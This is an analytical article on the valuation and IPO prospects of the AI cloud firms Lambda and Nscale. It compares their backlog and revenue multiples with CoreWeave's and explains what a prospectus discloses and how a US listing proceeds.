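Nscale has not gone public, so it has no IPO price. Before the IPO delay, it arranged convertible notes similar to those Lambda reportedly sought in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*, reported that the financing fell slightly short of the $3.5 billion Nscale wanted, with $1 billion from Nvidia still to come. According to Forkast, the notes convert at a double-digit discount to the IPO price, with a cap at a valuation of $30 billion. The cap sets only the highest price at which the lenders can be made to convert, and they convert at a lower price if Nscale lists for less. Forkast is therefore wrong to conclude that Nscale's value had doubled since March.

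In November, *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (Coglianese, 2026) relayed the first news that Nscale might delay its IPO. By 3 December, unnamed sources said the new target was the first quarter of 2027, most likely March. Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, while investors had suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. The company had previously stated that it had enough money for at least 12 months, but in November it disclosed that it would need more in 2027. It has slowed hiring until the IPO is done.

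### The case that Lambda is cheap

Lambda's investors pay 29 cents for each dollar of signed orders, compared with the 48 cents CoreWeave's shareholders were paying in June, or 77 cents counting CoreWeave's debt. If Lambda delivers what it has sold, its revenue will grow much faster than its price implies.

Lambda's annual revenue would be $7.3 billion if the Texas site opened and Anthropic paid $5.8 billion a year on top of the $1.5 billion that Lambda expects in 2026. Lambda's price, its existing debt and $13 billion to $17 billion of equipment for Texas total $30 billion to $34 billion, or 4.2 to 4.7 times that revenue. CoreWeave's equity and debt come to about 5.8 times its revenue, even after October's fall. At the same multiple, Lambda's business would be worth about $42 billion, and shareholders would have gained $8 billion to $12 billion on a post-money valuation of $18.5 billion.

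This is a good return, but it depends on several things going right and would not arrive before 2028. If neoclouds were then worth four times revenue instead of 5.8 times, the same shareholders would have lost between $1 billion and $5 billion, even with the site open and Anthropic paying in full.

The backlog comparison became much weaker in the autumn. At 40 percent below its June value, CoreWeave would also cost shareholders 29 cents per dollar of orders. CoreWeave is already delivering on its contracts and has almost nine times Lambda's revenue. Lambda would no longer be cheap on this measure, although CoreWeave would still look more expensive once its debt was counted.

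### The case that Lambda is expensive

The opposing argument is that Lambda's investors are paying more per dollar of 2026 revenue than CoreWeave's shareholders, whether or not debt is counted. Faster growth would justify the higher price, but Lambda expects to grow by about 114 to 150 percent in 2026, while CoreWeave grew by 168 percent in its latest quarter.

So the premium must be for the Anthropic contract, which has not begun and which Anthropic can cancel. Without it, Lambda's price is 97 cents per dollar of backlog. If Nscale lost its own Anthropic contract, the valuation range investors have suggested would still be only 27 to 32 cents per dollar of its remaining $58.8 billion backlog. The comparison is a little unfair to Lambda, because much of Nscale's remaining backlog also depends on unbuilt sites, while Lambda has already borrowed for several of its projects. But it is hard to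 explain a threefold difference by how far along the projects are.

Nscale's talks with investors are perhaps the strongest evidence. A valuation of $30 billion would have been 29 cents per dollar of backlog, the same ratio Lambda's investors agreed to in October. Fund managers considering Nscale offered 15 to 18 cents. At those ratios, Lambda's $50 billion backlog would put its value at $7.7 billion to $9.2 billion, close to the $9 billion that Forge estimated in June, before the contract.

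CoreWeave's shares support the same conclusion, but less strongly. If Lambda's equity and debt had lost 25 percent of their value, as CoreWeave's do in the example above, Lambda's equity would be worth about $10 billion.

Neither figure is a valuation of Lambda, and they don't confirm each other independently because both reflect the same nervous market. Lambda is also a stronger company than Nscale, with about three times the expected revenue, much smaller known losses and no power plant to build, so it probably deserves a higher ratio. Even so, the price reported on 6 October looks like a price from before the slide. If Blackstone and Coatue had not signed by then, they would have had a reason to reopen the discussion.

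### What Lambda's prospectus will have to show

A prospectus contains audited accounts and describes the business, its risks, its main shareholders and the intended use of the money. The first version of Nscale's prospectus left blanks for the number of shares, the price range, the proceeds and the banks' fees, which companies normally fill in just before they start selling shares. The rest was still informative, and similar disclosures from Lambda would answer many of the open questions about it.

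| What Nscale disclosed | What the same disclosure would show about Lambda |
|---|---|
| Anthropic can end its contract if financing or construction fails | which deadline Lambda missed, and whether Anthropic's right to cancel has lapsed |
| No committed financing for the largest project | how much Lambda must still raise for Texas, and whether Nvidia will back the loan |
| The largest customer's share of revenue | how far Lambda depends on Microsoft and Nvidia now |
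| Interim results, debt and cash | whether Lambda's losses grew along with its revenue in 2026 |
| Nvidia alone will hold non-voting shares | what Nvidia owns, and what rights come with it |
| Whether its money will last 12 months | how much Lambda needs from the IPO itself |

The accounts should also give the useful life that Lambda assumes for its GPUs. But US rules let a company black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts it files, so the price Anthropic pays per GPU might not appear.

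Lambda may have to publish more years of audited accounts than Nscale did. Nscale qualifies as an "emerging growth company," which lets it present two years of accounts instead of three and disclose less about executives' pay. Companies lose this status once their annual revenue reaches a limit that regulators set at $1.235 billion in 2022. Lambda was well below that limit in 2025 and expects to exceed it in 2026. If it submits a draft IPO filing before the end of 2026, it can generally keep using the lighter rules for up to a year. If it waits, investors would probably see a third year of accounts, which would help them judge how steady the business has been.

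### From confidential filing to first trading

An American IPO usually takes these steps:

1. The company hires banks, lawyers and an auditor and writes a draft prospectus. This often takes several months.
2. It submits the draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The staff usually reply with questions after about four weeks, and the company answers with amended drafts until they are satisfied.
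3. It publishes the prospectus and waits at least 15 days.
4. It adds a price range and a number of shares, and its managers spend a week or two meeting fund managers. The banks record how many shares each fund would buy and at what price.
5. The company and its banks set the final price, normally in the evening, and trading starts the next morning.
6. Existing shareholders wait to sell, commonly for 180 days. Nscale expects its directors, executives and nearly all other holders to accept this restriction, called a lock-up.

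The confidential stage varies most in length. Nscale submitted its first draft on 17 February 2026, amended it in May, June and August, and filed publicly about seven months after that first draft. The public stage is short when investors are willing to buy. CoreWeave published its prospectus on 3 March 2025 and was trading on 28 March. Anthropic sold its shares 23 days after filing publicly. By 5 December, Nscale had been in the public stage for 78 days, a sign of trouble over price rather than slow paperwork.

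After mid-February, a company going public generally needs audited accounts for the whole previous year. With Nscale now targeting March, its prospectus would therefore have to include full 2026 results, as would Lambda's for most of 2027. At CoreWeave's and Anthropic's pace, Lambda would have to publish its prospectus by about 10 January to list before the reported deadline on the Mubadala notes.

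Blackstone and Coatue would probably face a lock-up too. If Lambda listed in March, they could not sell for six months, until September. The largest listed AI cloud company has lost 40 percent of its value in a single month.
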